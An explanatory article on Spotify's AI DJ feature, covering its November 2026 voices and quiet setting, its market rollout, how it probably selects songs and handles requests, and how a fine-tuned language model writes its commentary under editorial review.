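# Spotify's AI DJ, its nine new voices and its quiet setting

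## What the DJ is and what changed in November 2026

Spotify's DJ is a feature of the company's music-streaming app that picks songs for one listener, plays them in an open-ended run and introduces some of them in a synthetic voice. Only subscribers to Premium, the paid version of Spotify, can use it. The company launched it in February 2023 with a single English-speaking voice. On 10 November 2026 it began rolling out nine new voices, along with a setting that removes most of the talk between songs, to Premium subscribers in every market where DJ already operated. (A market, in Spotify's usage, is a country or territory in which it offers a feature.)

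Seven of the new voices speak English and two speak Spanish. Begeek's *Le DJ IA de Spotify gagne de nouvelles voix* (2026) lists three American accents, one each from Britain, Ireland, Australia and India, and two Mexican ones. Spotify calls each voice, together with its name and manner of speaking, a persona. According to TecStudio's *Spotify amplia vozes do DJ com IA e deixa reduzir os comentários* (2026), a Brazilian report that draws on TechCrunch's coverage, the original English persona, X, stays, while the two new Spanish personas replace Livi, previously the only one in Spanish. French, German, Italian and Brazilian Portuguese still have one persona each, which Spotify announced in May in *Your Personalized DJ Experience Is Expanding With 4 New Languages*. The total therefore rises from six to fourteen, but only English and Spanish speakers can choose between voices in their own language.

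Begeek argues that the DJ's voice matters because a good recommendation fails when delivered in the wrong tone. Davies (2026) criticizes the existing voice more bluntly in *Spotify’s AI DJ voice is jarring, but that’s about to change*.

The other addition is a quiet setting, which mostly stops the DJ's talking while the songs continue. Washenko (2026), in *Spotify adds new voices for its AI DJ*, describes this as listening to a DJ mix without the commentary. That is a slight overstatement, because the DJ still gives a few short spoken responses. El Khyat (2026), in *Spotify's AI DJ can finally stop talking between songs*, notes that people who use the setting keep their personalised recommendations. Listeners can find the new options by searching for "DJ" in the app and opening the three-dot menu.

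The quiet setting is a bit of a change for Spotify, which had argued for years that the commentary was the point of DJ. When it announced the Spanish version in 2024, Spotify claimed that listeners who hear commentary are more likely to play a song they would otherwise have skipped. Xavier Jernigan, the employee whose voice X imitates, made the same case in a radio report that Michigan Public (2024) carried that November. Spotify declined to share the research behind the claim. El Khyat interprets the setting as a response to complaints but doesn't cite any. According to TecStudio, Spotify says it added the setting because people may want DJ at times when they would otherwise have put on a playlist.

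### What a session sounds like

A session is one continuous stretch of listening to DJ. To start one, a listener searches for "DJ" and presses play, and a mix of music and commentary begins, according to Spotify's *DJ evoluciona con solicitudes en español, peticiones por texto y recomendaciones personalizadas*, a 2025 post in Spanish and English. Emily Galloway, Spotify's head of product design for personalisation, told Spotify's newsroom that her team had the voice introduce itself playfully, as an AI that doesn't set timers or turn on lights.

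The DJ then plays a run of songs, which Spotify described in May 2026 as a mix of the listener's favourites, songs they haven't heard in years and new releases. According to El Khyat, the voice returns every few songs to comment on an artist, a genre or the listener's habits.

The DJ plays songs in blocks that Spotify calls sections. Tapping the DJ button, at the bottom right of the screen, ends the current section and starts another with a different genre, artist or mood. At first, this was the main way to steer the DJ. Since 2025, listeners can also hold the button, wait for a beep, and ask aloud for some combination of artist, genre, mood and activity. Spotify's examples include "electronic beats for a midday run" and "cry-in-the-car songs". Listeners can also type their requests, and the app offers three suggestions. Requests for podcasts or audiobooks get no result.

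A listener who does none of this keeps getting music; The Verge, reporting on the Spanish voice in 2024, called the playlist endless. Begeek compares DJ to radio, which is fair for passive listening. But DJ assembles a separate programme for each subscriber instead of addressing everyone at once, and it comments on what that subscriber has been playing.

### The software behind the voice

When Spotify announced the Spanish version in 2024, it said the DJ combines its personalisation technology, generative AI "in the hands of our expert music editors", and an AI voice. All three kinds of software are also used outside music.

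DJ's personalisation technology is a recommender system, software that predicts what a person will want to hear and ranks songs accordingly. Spotify relied on such software long before DJ. Galloway traces its use back through the app's Home and Search pages to Discover Weekly, which she calls the company's first successful algorithm-driven playlist.

Generative AI produces text, sound or images. The kind that handles words is called a language model, and it is trained on text so that it can write or interpret language. DJ uses generative AI for its commentary. Spotify's phrase about editors' hands doesn't make clear how much of the wording comes from the software and how much from the staff, and the company didn't name a model in that announcement.

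Text-to-speech turns the written words into a synthetic voice. Spotify bought Sonantic for this, and said when it announced the deal that Sonantic's technology creates realistic voices from text. Galloway describes the purchase as part of the effort to give DJ an approachable personality.

The recommender system runs first because the language model needs to know which songs to write about. Text-to-speech runs last because it needs the finished script. Because the voice comes last, Spotify can swap or mute it without affecting the choice of music. The November update added nine new voices and a quiet setting.

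Galloway also says that before generative AI a service like this would have needed thousands of writers, voice actors and producers. That seems to explain why DJ appeared in 2023 and not a decade earlier. Spotify could already personalise a playlist for each subscriber, but it had no affordable way to write and record individual remarks.

### From two countries to more than 95 markets

Spotify released DJ in February 2023 as a beta, a version it still considered unfinished. Premium subscribers in the United States and Canada could use it in the mobile app. Its only voice, X, spoke English. The Verge noted then that Spotify called X the "first model for DJ", and guessed that listeners would eventually be able to choose among voices and presenting styles, from upbeat to relaxed. That choice did not arrive in English until November 2026.

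The United Kingdom and Ireland followed in May 2023. On 8 August Spotify extended DJ to 50 markets, with commentary in English in all of them. That number slightly overstates DJ's reach. Spotify's list includes Australia, Nigeria and the Philippines, but also small countries such as Nauru, Palau, Kiribati and Tonga, and it leaves out Germany, France, Brazil, Japan and India.

Spotify also began to use DJ for special occasions. Through August 2023, DJ supplied commentary on hip-hop for the genre's fiftieth anniversary. At the end of 2024, Spotify ran an edition tied to Wrapped, its yearly summary of each user's listening, in which the voice talked subscribers through their year and their use of DJ.

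Spanish came in July 2024, with Livi, whom Spotify modelled on Olivia Quiroz Roa, one of its music editors in Mexico City. The company opened DJ in Spain and in 17 named Latin American countries at the same time. It did give reasons for this expansion: it had millions of Spanish-speaking listeners, and social-media conversation about DJ in Spanish had risen by more than 215 per cent over a few months. (Spotify gave no base figure, so the percentage could describe a flood of demand or a trickle.)

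In 2025 Spotify gave listeners more control over the DJ but added no new languages. It introduced spoken requests in English in more than 60 markets, and on 23 September extended them to Android Auto, Google's system for car screens. Typed requests and requests in Spanish came later, probably in the autumn, since Spotify suggested asking for spooky tunes for a Halloween party. Early in 2026 it put a DJ button on the app's Home screen, in English and in six countries: the United States, Canada, the United Kingdom, Australia, Sweden and Ireland.

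French, German, Italian and Brazilian Portuguese followed in May 2026. Spotify opened DJ in Austria, Brazil, France, Germany, Italy, Portugal, South Korea, Switzerland and other markets, and put the total at over 75. By 10 November, TecStudio was reporting more than 95 markets and more than 94 million Premium listeners, both figures from Spotify, with the number of languages still at six. If the two market totals count the same thing, Spotify added about twenty markets in half a year without adding a language. DJ still isn't available everywhere, and El Khyat, writing for a Moroccan newspaper, warns that the update doesn't mean everyone in Morocco can use it.

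### The beta label and the late arrivals

Spotify was still calling DJ a beta in May 2026, more than three years after the launch. The November reports by TecStudio, Begeek and El Khyat don't mention the label, so it is unclear whether DJ is still in beta. What "beta" still means for a feature of this size is also unclear. Spotify has used the label alongside a promise to keep changing DJ and, in the 2025 post on spoken requests, a warning about what the feature can't do.

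In the May announcement, Spotify said that it had worked with local teams to create a voice for each language, but it hasn't explained why Germany, France and other large markets had to wait three years, until 2026.

Language may partly explain where Spotify offers DJ. Most places on the August 2023 list use English officially or widely, Spain and much of Latin America joined when DJ added Spanish, and France and Germany joined when it added French and German. However, Sweden has had DJ since 2023 without a Swedish voice, and India was missing from the 2023 list despite its many English speakers. South Korea joined in May 2026 although DJ still has no Korean voice, so Spotify can't have required a local-language voice everywhere.

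European regulation is a weaker guess for what kept DJ out of France and Germany. Ireland, Sweden and Malta had DJ by August 2023 and Spain by July 2024, and all four are in the European Union, so a general EU ban can't have been the cause. Music licensing or commercial priorities could have been, but Spotify's announcements contain no evidence for either.

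## How the DJ chooses songs and answers requests

Spotify's recommender system chooses the songs that DJ introduces, but the company has described how only in outline. On DJ's help page, Spotify promises favourites along with new genres, playlists and artists that suit the listener's taste. Spotify has published much more about how its recommendations work in general, and its researchers have described in detail one way to turn a written request into a list of songs. These are good clues to how DJ works, but Spotify hasn't confirmed that DJ follows either account step by step.

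### The data that goes in

Spotify builds a "taste profile" for each user from what they search for, play, skip and save. In its general guide to recommendations, last updated in March 2026, Spotify calls this the most important input. The company also uses each person's approximate location, device, language and age, and the accounts they follow. For example, if someone plays classical music on a computer, Spotify might recommend similar music on that computer's Home page.

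When many users choose the same search result, Spotify becomes more likely to recommend it to others who search for similar things. It also considers facts about the song, such as genre and release date, which presumably helps with songs that few people have played yet.

The guide covers the whole app, including podcasts and audiobooks, so it doesn't establish which of these inputs DJ uses. DJ certainly uses listening history. When Spotify announced DJ requests, it said DJ responds using the request, "listening history, music preferences, and more". DJ also plays songs a listener hasn't heard in years, which requires a long record of past listening. It is unclear whether age, location or device affects DJ's choices.

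### Finding candidate songs

Scoring every song in the catalogue for every listener would be slow. Spotify's French rival Deezer offers more than 120 million tracks, according to *Text2Playlist* (2025), a paper from its research team. Large recommender systems therefore usually work in two stages. A quick method narrows the catalogue to a manageable set of candidates, and a slower, more careful method ranks them.

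Collaborative filtering is a common way to find candidates. It uses many people's behaviour to work out which songs belong together. Suppose thousands of playlists contain both song P and song Q. The software represents each song as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adjusts the numbers until songs that often appear in the same playlists have similar embeddings. Someone who loves P then gets Q as a candidate, even if the software has no information about how either song sounds.

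Editors can also supply candidates. Spotify's *Humans + Machines* explains how the company makes some of its themed playlists. An editor assembles a pool of songs, and software chooses from it for each listener. The pool for a playlist called Songs to Sing in the Car might contain pop, indie, rock and hip-hop. A rock fan and a hip-hop fan would get different songs, but an editor would have judged all of them singable. In an interview from around DJ's launch, Spotify defended the editors' role, saying "Algorithms don't go out to concerts, people do." The company calls its mixture of algorithms and editors "algotorial".

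DJ's sections could come from pools like these. Tom's Guide's *I've been using Spotify DJ for a month* reports that DJ sticks to a theme for a few songs and then changes it, as one would expect if editors had prepared the themes. But software could also group songs by genre or decade on its own. Spotify says that DJ's suggestions draw on its editors' insights, which fits both explanations.

### Ranking the familiar against the new

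The simplest way to rank candidate songs is by how likely the listener is to play each one to the end, which favours songs they already know. Tony Jebara, then Spotify's head of machine learning, told Fortune (2020) that it's easy to get people to listen by giving them what they already listen to. But they may get bored, even of a song they have been playing for weeks. Jebara said Spotify therefore also used AI to decide when to add surprises to personalised playlists.

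Listeners' own wishes also conflict. The critic Kelefa Sanneh pointed out in Michigan Public's *Will Spotify's AI DJ make you listen longer?* (2024) that people want to hear what everyone likes but also want to hear only what they like themselves.

This example, with invented numbers, shows how much the balance between familiar and new songs matters. Each of five candidate songs has a familiarity score, for how well the listener knows and likes the song or artist, and a novelty score, for how fresh the song would be to them. The blended score is 0.6 × familiarity + 0.4 × novelty.

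| Candidate (invented) | Familiarity | Novelty | Rank by familiarity | Blended score | New rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: played daily this month | 0.95 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.59 | 3 |
| B: a favourite from last year | 0.80 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.54 | 4 |
| C: loved, but unheard for four years | 0.60 | 0.60 | 3 | 0.60 | 2 |
| D: new release by a favourite artist | 0.45 | 0.90 | 4 | 0.63 | 1 |
| E: song by an unknown artist | 0.10 | 0.95 | 5 | 0.44 | 5 |

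If familiarity alone decides the ranking, the song the listener has heard every day this month comes first. Giving novelty some weight moves the new release and the forgotten favourite to the top. Song E, by the unknown artist, stays last, but it would rise to third place, above both current favourites, if novelty counted for half the score. The songs and the listener are the same in each ranking, so the order changes only because of the weights, which somebody at Spotify, or some automated process, has to set.

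DJ plays music in sections, so it could fill one with old favourites and the next with new releases, without comparing the two on a single blended score. Spotify hasn't published its method or the proportions of favourites, forgotten songs and new releases.

### What a skip does

Skipping a song changes the listener's taste profile. In the invented example, if the listener skipped song D and the system halved its score, the song would drop from 0.63 to about 0.32 and from first place to last. A real system might also lower the scores of similar songs, or wait for several skips before reacting.

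A skip is hard to interpret, though. The listener may dislike the song, be tired of a song they love, or not want a ballad at the gym. Spotify hasn't explained how much weight DJ gives to a skip. Some listeners complain that DJ keeps playing songs they have skipped many times, so a skip's effect may be weak or short-lived.

Listeners have clearer ways to reject songs. According to Spotify, tapping "not interested" on a recommendation reduces similar ones, and excluding a track from the taste profile gives it less influence on future recommendations. Premium users can also hide a track and then snooze it, which keeps Spotify from suggesting it anywhere for 30 days. That should include DJ, and since all DJ listeners have Premium, snoozing looks like the best way to deal with a single song that keeps recurring.

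### From a request to a list of songs

Listeners can override some of the DJ's choices by making requests. In July 2026 Spotify launched a chatbot called Talk to Spotify, which can control playback, answer trivia questions and analyse a user's listening history, according to Android Authority's *Spotify is putting a conversational chatbot right inside its app* (2026). The current DJ help page refers readers to the chatbot and tells them to tap a microphone to speak, instead of holding down the DJ button as before.

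The range of requests has grown too. Spotify suggests saying "Make it more upbeat" to change what is playing, or asking when you first played a song. It also invites requests for podcasts and audiobooks, which it said in 2025 would get no result from DJ. Spotify seems to have lifted that restriction, although it's hard to tell which features belong to DJ and which to the chatbot. The chatbot's help page gives many of the same examples and links to DJ as a "curated listening experience".

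One of Spotify's original example requests is "electronic beats for a midday run". Software first has to convert the request to text if the listener says it aloud instead of typing it. The system then has to interpret the words. Here "electronic" is a genre and "midday run" is an activity, with no artist or explicit mood.

The activity is the difficult part, because a keyword search for "run" would find songs with that word in the title, including slow ones. The system has to connect running with music that people like to run to. One solution is to translate the request into descriptions that the catalogue already contains, such as genre or tempo, and then search for those. Deezer's *Text2Playlist* combines query extraction, song metadata, a language model and the company's existing recommender system, and Deezer has put it into service. Spotify's researchers tried a different solution, training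 a language model to go straight from the request to the songs.

Finally, the system has to fit the results to the person. Two people could make this request and get different songs, one mostly house and the other mostly drum and bass. Language models may help here. In *Read Between the Tracks*, Hausberger, Jósár and Schedl gave five models lists of songs to rank for a particular user and purpose. The models ranked songs that suited both the user and the purpose above those that suited only one or neither. The test was preliminary and used ready-made lists, so it offers little evidence about finding the songs in the first place.

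DJ then updates the session with the new songs. Spotify has documented the start and end of this process, but not which models or search methods it uses in between.

### Text2Tracks

The most detailed public account of how Spotify might do the middle part is *Text2Tracks* (Palumbo, Penha and colleagues, 2025). It starts from a problem with ordinary chatbots, which answer music requests by writing out artists and titles one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Another program then has to match each title to a recording. Long titles take longer to write, and the words in a title often reveal little about the music.

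Text2Tracks produces a code for each track instead of its name. The researchers took Flan-T5, a Google language model, and trained it further on pairs of a request and the code of a suitable track. They had no large collection of real requests, so they used playlists with long descriptive titles, such as "chill lofi vibes to focus", treating each title as a request and the playlist's songs as good answers. This gave them about a million pairs, with roughly 75,000 different titles and 500,000 tracks.

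Much of the paper is about how to design the codes. In the best version, similar songs have similar codes. The researchers first made an embedding for each track by collaborative filtering, based on which tracks appear together in playlists. They then approximated each embedding as a weighted sum of a few vectors from a shared dictionary:

t ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₛvₛ

Here t is the track's embedding, the v's are the dictionary's vectors, and the a's are weights, nearly all of them zero. The code lists the vectors with non-zero weights, from the largest absolute weight to the smallest, with the sign of each weight. In an invented example, a track with weights of −0.8 on vector 12, 0.5 on vector 40 and 0.1 on vector 7 would get the code −12, +40, +7. Another track whose code starts with −12, +40 would probably appeal to similar listeners. Very similar tracks can share a code, and the system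 then puts the more popular one first.

For the test, Palumbo and colleagues used 513 titles of playlists made by Spotify's professional editors. The score is how many of the system's first ten suggested tracks are also in the editors' playlist, averaged over all the titles.

| How the model represents a track | Average matches in the first ten |
|---|---|
| Artist name and song title | 0.182 |
| A random number | 0.140 |
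| A number for the artist, then one for the track | 0.185 |
| The same, with a dedicated token for each of 50,000 popular artists | 0.239 |
| A learned code based on playlist titles | 0.180 |
| A learned code based on which tracks share playlists | 0.270 |

The best codes beat artist names and titles by 48 per cent. They were also faster, since the model had to produce only three tokens per track instead of about fifteen. Of the two learned codes, the one based on which songs people put together was much more useful than the one based on what people called their playlists.

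Text2Tracks also did better than more traditional search methods. Keyword search scored 0.101, and a system trained to compare the meanings of playlist titles scored 0.119. However, both used only playlist titles, and might have done better with lyrics or descriptions of the sound. The researchers also suspect that part of their system's advantage comes from learning which songs are popular. When they asked for "Christmas Hits", it returned the classics, while the other systems returned lesser-known Christmas songs. They mention a baseline that always suggests the most popular tracks but don't report its score, so it's hard to know how much popularity contributed.

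Even the best score, 0.270, amounts to roughly one matching track for every four requests. The score is low partly because the test data contain only about five correct tracks per title, while there may be hundreds of other good songs for a run that the editors didn't include. The score is useful for comparing systems, but it doesn't measure how often a listener would be happy with the songs.

Spotify hasn't confirmed whether DJ uses Text2Tracks. The researchers tested the system on stored data and never mention DJ, and Spotify's announcement of DJ requests doesn't name the system. Text2Tracks also couldn't choose DJ's songs by itself. It uses only the request, not the listener's history, so everyone who typed the same words would get the same songs. New releases would also be a problem, because a song that came out this morning is in hardly any playlists and the model hasn't learned its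 code.

Spotify has put the general approach to use for podcasts, though. Palumbo and colleagues planned to try it there, and *Deploying Semantic ID-based Generative Retrieval for Large-Scale Podcast Discovery at Spotify* (2026) describes a deployed system of this type. This makes it more plausible that DJ uses something similar for music, but doesn't prove it.

### Why the same songs come back

Repetition is a common complaint about DJ. TechRadar's *I dismissed Spotify’s AI DJ for years* calls repeated songs and genres one of DJ's biggest setbacks, and its reviewer gave up on the feature for a long time partly for that reason. On Spotify's forum, listeners describe hearing the same handful of tracks every time they start a session. Nobody outside Spotify knows how common the repetition is, since people who are happy with DJ have little reason to post there.

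The most likely cause is a feedback loop. DJ plays a song that the listener has often played before. The listener lets it run, perhaps because they're driving or cooking, and Spotify counts the play as further evidence that they like the song, so DJ plays it again. This can happen even when the system works as designed, if it treats listening as a sign of liking and doesn't penalise songs it has played recently. Spotify's default shuffle makes recently played songs less likely to repeat, but it is unclear whether DJ does the same.

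Some repetition may come from a problem with synchronising devices, which a better recommender system wouldn't fix. In *Dj repeats same songs*, a thread on Spotify's forum, a listener describes switching from phone to computer and back. The phone resumed from where it had stopped and played the same songs with the same commentary, and pressing the DJ button didn't help. It looked as if the app had stored a finished playlist on the phone.

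The TechRadar reviewer found that DJ improved after they listened to a wider range of music, and recommends it mainly to people who play different genres and artists every day. This fits the feedback-loop explanation, because a more varied history gives the system more to choose from. But it also means DJ is not much use to people who hoped it would broaden their taste. The reviewer also welcomes requests as a way to take control, and listeners can use them to ask for unfamiliar music directly, as in another of Spotify's examples, "Surprise me with some indie tracks I've never heard before".

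Text2Tracks adjusts variety through its search method, which builds several groups of suggestions and penalises a group for choosing the same codes as the others. As Palumbo and colleagues increased the penalty, the range of artists kept growing. Accuracy also improved at first, peaked at a penalty of about 0.25 and then declined, so a little more variety needn't make recommendations worse. However, this is variety within one list, and a system could still produce a varied list and repeat it the next day.

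Spotify's staff have replied to complaints about repetition on the forum. They said they couldn't give a date for a fix and advised people to keep the app up to date. They didn't explain the cause.

The November update probably won't make DJ less repetitive, because Spotify didn't announce any change to how it picks songs. Davies (2026), in *Spotify’s AI DJ is getting 9 new personas*, claims that the update leaves the feature's "biggest issue" unfixed, which is fair if that issue is repetition.

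### Music that has to be in order

Requests for classical music are harder to answer. Someone who asks for a symphony usually wants all of its movements, in order and without interruption. Streaming services generally store each movement as a separate track, so a system that chooses tracks individually can easily return only one movement, or several in the wrong order.

Text2Tracks shows how this could happen. The model is trained on one request and one track at a time, so it never learns that one track should follow another. The test score for a list of ten tracks also doesn't depend on their order. If several movements shared a code, the system would put the most popular first, so Beethoven's Seventh Symphony might begin with its famous second movement. The penalty that increases variety could also push the other movements off the list. DJ may work differently, but any system that ranks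 tracks separately would need an extra rule to recognise a complete work and keep it together.

Spotify hasn't promised that DJ can play a symphony in order, and its 2025 list of what listeners can ask DJ for doesn't include albums or individual works. For now, the safest way is to open the album and play it.

### Whether artists can pay for a place

Spotify lets some artists and record labels promote songs through a scheme called Discovery Mode. They choose the songs that matter most to them, and Spotify adds this choice as a signal to its recommendation algorithms, which makes the songs more likely to appear but doesn't guarantee it. Artists pay nothing upfront, but Spotify takes 30 per cent of the recording royalties from streams of the song in the parts of the app where the scheme operates, according to *What is Spotify's Discovery Mode?*, a help page from the music distributor LANDR.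 Among other conditions, an artist must have at least three eligible songs and 25,000 monthly listeners.

DJ doesn't appear to be one of those parts. Spotify's *Discovery Mode contexts* lists Spotify Radio, Autoplay (which keeps music going after an album or playlist ends), and the Daily, Artist, Mood, Decade and Genre Mixes. Spotify's *Discovery Mode* gives artists the same three categories. Spotify's general guide says that the signal affects "personalised listening sessions", which sounds like DJ, but the list is more specific, so it's better evidence. Still, Spotify introduces the list with "currently include" and never expressly rules DJ out.

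Promotion could still affect DJ indirectly. If a listener hears a promoted song on Spotify Radio and saves it, the save becomes part of their taste profile, and DJ may later play the song as a favourite. Spotify wouldn't charge the artist a commission on that play, even though the promotion helped cause it. The effect could be sizeable, since Spotify tells artists that Discovery Mode increases saves by 50 per cent on average, according to its statistical modelling. That figure comes from a sales page, though, and Spotify hasn't published anything about how often DJ later plays promoted songs.

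Spotify says that, in addition to Discovery Mode, the cost of content and whether it can make money from it may influence its recommendations in some cases, and it makes no exception for DJ.

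## How the commentary is written

A language model writes DJ's commentary, guided by examples and feedback from Spotify's music editors. Spotify has described the people involved and the model it used in 2024. It hasn't published the model's instructions, so the best evidence for some steps comes from its other AI features.

According to *Contextualized Recommendations*, a set of online notes, several companies have reported that users click more when a language model explains each recommendation. But the model explains a choice the recommender system has already made.

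This makes the explanations a little suspect. Xavier Jernigan, the voice of X, told Michigan Public that it helps when listeners know "the why" behind a recommendation. But a recommender system that uses embeddings may have no reason that can be put into a sentence, except that the song's embedding is close to those of other songs the listener likes. Unless the recommender passes on more than that, the language model has to come up with a plausible reason itself. It might say "because you love folk" to a listener who does love folk, even though the song was chosen for another reason.

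### The facts behind a line

A language model's training data doesn't include what one subscriber played last spring, and its training may have ended before a new song came out. Spotify has to put such facts into the prompt, the text the model receives each time it writes.

The closest look at one of these prompts comes from Spotify's *Inside the Archive*, an engineering post about the 2025 edition of Wrapped, for which a language model wrote short reports on notable days in a user's year. For each report, Spotify gave the model:

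- a detailed log of what the user played that day
- a summary of the day's statistics
- the user's overall Wrapped data
- the category of the day, meaning what made it interesting
- the reports it had already written, so that it wouldn't repeat itself
- the user's country, for spelling and vocabulary.

Spotify's engineers gave the model precalculated statistics because language models "are bad at math". That claim seems inconsistent with what the strongest models can now do, but ordinary code is still a cheaper and safer way to count plays.

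The model was also instructed to use a witty, sincere and quietly playful tone, and to avoid drugs, alcohol, sex, violence and offensive language. If DJ follows the same rules, it probably has some trouble introducing country and hip-hop songs, which often mention those subjects.

DJ needs much the same information about the listener, plus facts about the song and artist. Suppose it is about to play "Paper Lanterns" by Mara Quill, both invented, and the prompt contains these facts:

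- The song came out in 2016, on Quill's second album.
- She recorded it in her aunt's kitchen in Cork.
- The listener played it 41 times in 2021 and hasn't played it since.

### One good line and two bad ones

A good line might be: "You played this 41 times in 2021 and haven't played it since. Mara Quill recorded it in her aunt's kitchen in Cork. Here's 'Paper Lanterns'."

A generic line might be: "Up next, a really special song from an artist with a sound all her own. I think you're going to love it."

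A line with a factual error might read, "You couldn't get enough of this in 2021. From Mara Quill's debut album, here's 'Paper Lanterns'."

Two checks are enough to separate them: whether every claim in the line matches the supplied facts, and whether the line still works for a different song.

| Line | Do the claims match the facts? | Would it suit another song? |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Yes | No |
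| Generic | It has almost no claims to check | Yes, nearly any song |
| Factual error | No, the song is on her second album | No |

The generic line passes the fact check because it contains almost no information. Training a model by penalising only errors will push it towards lines like that one. The line with the error is specific and lively, so a reviewer who judged only style might prefer it to the good one.

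Some faults are harder to classify. If the model wrote that Quill recorded the song in Cork, "where she grew up", the claim might be true, but a strict check would remove it because nothing in the prompt supports it. If Spotify's records had merged two artists called Mara Quill, the line could match the supplied facts and still describe the wrong person, though an editor who knew her music might notice.

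It is unclear whether DJ runs checks like these on each line before speaking it. For Wrapped, Spotify used a language model to judge a sample of the reports, and people also reviewed the output. The engineers then revised the prompt and tried again. Sampling is good at finding repeated patterns, such as a joke that turns up in every tenth report, but much worse at finding rare errors. If one line in a thousand contained a false statement, a random sample of 500 lines would miss them all about 61 per cent of the time.

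### What the editors do

A few weeks after DJ's launch, Spotify described a "Writers' Room" in which music experts, culture experts, data curators and scriptwriters worked with generative AI. J.J. Italiano, then the company's head of global hits, said its editorial team included hundreds of experts around the world. Ziad Sultan, its vice-president of personalisation, said the Writers' Room let Spotify ensure that the commentary was accurate and relevant. He gave no figures, so his claim is better read as an aim than a result.

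The editors can't be checking every line. If each of DJ's 94 million listeners heard just one new personal remark a week, a team of 500 editors would each have to approve 188,000 a week.

Editors can do work that Spotify reuses, though. The sentence about the aunt's kitchen is the same for everyone who hears "Paper Lanterns", so an editor could write or check it once. Only the sentence about the 41 plays has to be personal. DJ's 2024 Wrapped edition combined remarks about the listener with Spotify editors' expertise on the year's top tracks and artists.

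Editors can also teach the model by example, as Spotify's research division described in a December 2024 post on personalised narratives. The post covers both DJ and the short written explanations that Spotify puts next to some recommendations. According to ZenML's *LLM-Powered Personalized Music Recommendations and AI DJ Commentary*, a summary of that work, editors wrote "golden examples" of good explanations and kept giving feedback on the model's output. The summary also says that DJ's editors have genre expertise and cultural insight, and that generative AI tools let Spotify apply this knowledge more widely.

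It is less clear how much of the script exists before a session starts. ZenML describes DJ's commentary as real-time. But the forum user whose phone went back to old songs also heard the old commentary again, which suggests the app stores at least some of it. Both could be true if Spotify writes each remark shortly before a block of songs and stores it until the listener gets there.

### Which model writes it

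When Spotify launched DJ in February 2023, it said the feature used technology from OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. It didn't name a particular model.

By the end of 2024 Spotify was using Llama, a family of language models from Meta. Llama is open-weight, so other companies can download it, run it on their own computers and train it further. Meta's *How Spotify is using Llama to create personalized recommendations* (2024) lists DJ's commentary in English and Spanish as one of the uses.

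Spotify wanted a model that already knew a lot about music, podcasts and audiobooks and could handle many kinds of task. It also wanted built-in safeguards and a large community of outside developers whose tools and improvements it could use. Cost and speed seem to have mattered most for DJ. Spotify compared external and open-source models and concluded that small versions of Llama, after it trained them further, wrote commentary as good as the leading alternatives did, at lower cost and with less delay.

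Llama may no longer be the model behind DJ. ZenML's *Scaling LLM Inference with Multi-Accelerator Strategy for Recommendations and Safety* (2026) describes Spotify training Gemma, Google's family of open-weight models, on its own data. Training Gemma and running some models on Google's chips together cut costs by 30 to 40 per cent on certain workloads. The summary mentions DJ among the features that benefit from these changes but doesn't specify which model writes DJ's commentary.

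Llama is the last model Spotify is known to have used for DJ's scripts, but the evidence is two years old and covers only English and Spanish. Spotify might have used a different model from the start for the four languages it added in 2026.

### How Spotify trained Llama

Spotify first gave open-source models only instructions and sometimes a few examples. The explanations they wrote credited songs to the wrong artists, varied in tone and included made-up facts. In response, Spotify used the editors' examples, improved the prompts, trained the models further and tested them with scenarios designed to provoke mistakes.

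ZenML lists four training methods:

- **Extended pre-training** gives the model more text to learn from, in this case presumably about music and other audio.
- **Supervised instruction fine-tuning** shows it instructions paired with good answers, such as the facts about "Paper Lanterns" and the good line.
- **Reinforcement learning from human feedback** uses people's judgements of the model's answers to train a scoring system, and then adjusts the model to get higher scores.
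- **Direct preference optimisation** skips the scoring system and learns from pairs of answers. Given the good line and the generic one, it makes the good line more probable relative to the generic one than it was before.

The summary doesn't specify which of these methods Spotify used for DJ.

The training data came from Spotify's own examples, from music experts and from other language models. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, which makes it expensive to run for millions of listeners. A company can instead use a model of that size to generate training examples for a smaller one. The smaller model may also learn the larger one's mistakes, so somebody has to filter the examples.

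Spotify tested models with one to eight billion parameters on tasks from its own business. It chose the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and trained it on ten such tasks at once. Spotify wanted a model that could, among other things, identify topics and detect unsafe content, so the ten tasks may have included similar work. They may not have included writing commentary for DJ.

A small model is also quicker, which helps if a remark has to be ready before the next song. Spotify speeds it up further with prompt caching, which processes the unchanging part of the prompt once and reuses the result. It also uses quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely. An eight-billion-parameter model takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, but only about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits.

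### What the tests found

The December 2024 work produced several results, each with a different comparison.

| What Spotify tested | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations with a written explanation | Recommendations without one | In some cases, users were up to four times as likely to click |
| DJ commentary from small, further-trained Llama models | External and open-source models | About as good, cheaper and faster |
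| Llama 3.1 8B on Spotify's tasks, before further training | Spotify's existing specialised software | Competitive |
| Llama 3.1 8B after training on ten tasks | The same model before that training | Up to 14 per cent better |
| The trained model's general knowledge | The same model before that training | Almost unchanged |

The fourfold increase in clicks came from written explanations on the screen, not from DJ's voice. It was also a best case, with the strongest effect for niche music, podcasts and audiobooks that users knew little about. Few people click on an unfamiliar name, so going from one click per hundred recommendations to four would be a fourfold increase. Meta, which was advertising Llama, leaves out these limits and presents the result as if it held for recommendations in general, but the narrower claim is more believable.

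"Up to 14 per cent" suggests that most tasks improved by less. It is also unclear whether the figure is relative or in percentage points. A score of 50 would become 57 in the first case and 64 in the second. The comparison is with Llama before Spotify trained it, not with a rival model, so the result mainly shows that Llama got better at Spotify's tasks after this training, as expected.

Spotify measured general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers 57 subjects, from law to physics, but doesn't test whether a model can introduce a song. Training a model on narrow tasks can make it forget other things, and the nearly unchanged score suggests that this didn't happen here.

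The result for DJ's commentary is the most relevant, but the summary gives no scores for it and doesn't identify the judges. None of these results shows how often the commentary is true.

*Contextualizing Spotify's Audiobook List Recommendations with Descriptive Shelves* (2025) takes a more controlled approach to a similar problem. Language models first label each audiobook using a fixed set of categories, and the system then groups a user's recommendations under headings such as "Uplifting Women's Fiction". Headings this short leave little room for invention. DJ's commentary is longer and chattier, which makes it more fun but also more likely to contain errors.

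### Wrong facts, wrong names and stock phrases

Spotify doesn't appear to have published an error rate for DJ. In its early experiments, the models invented facts and misattributed songs. These errors show what can go wrong, but not how often DJ makes such mistakes today, because they occurred in written explanations before Spotify had corrected the models.

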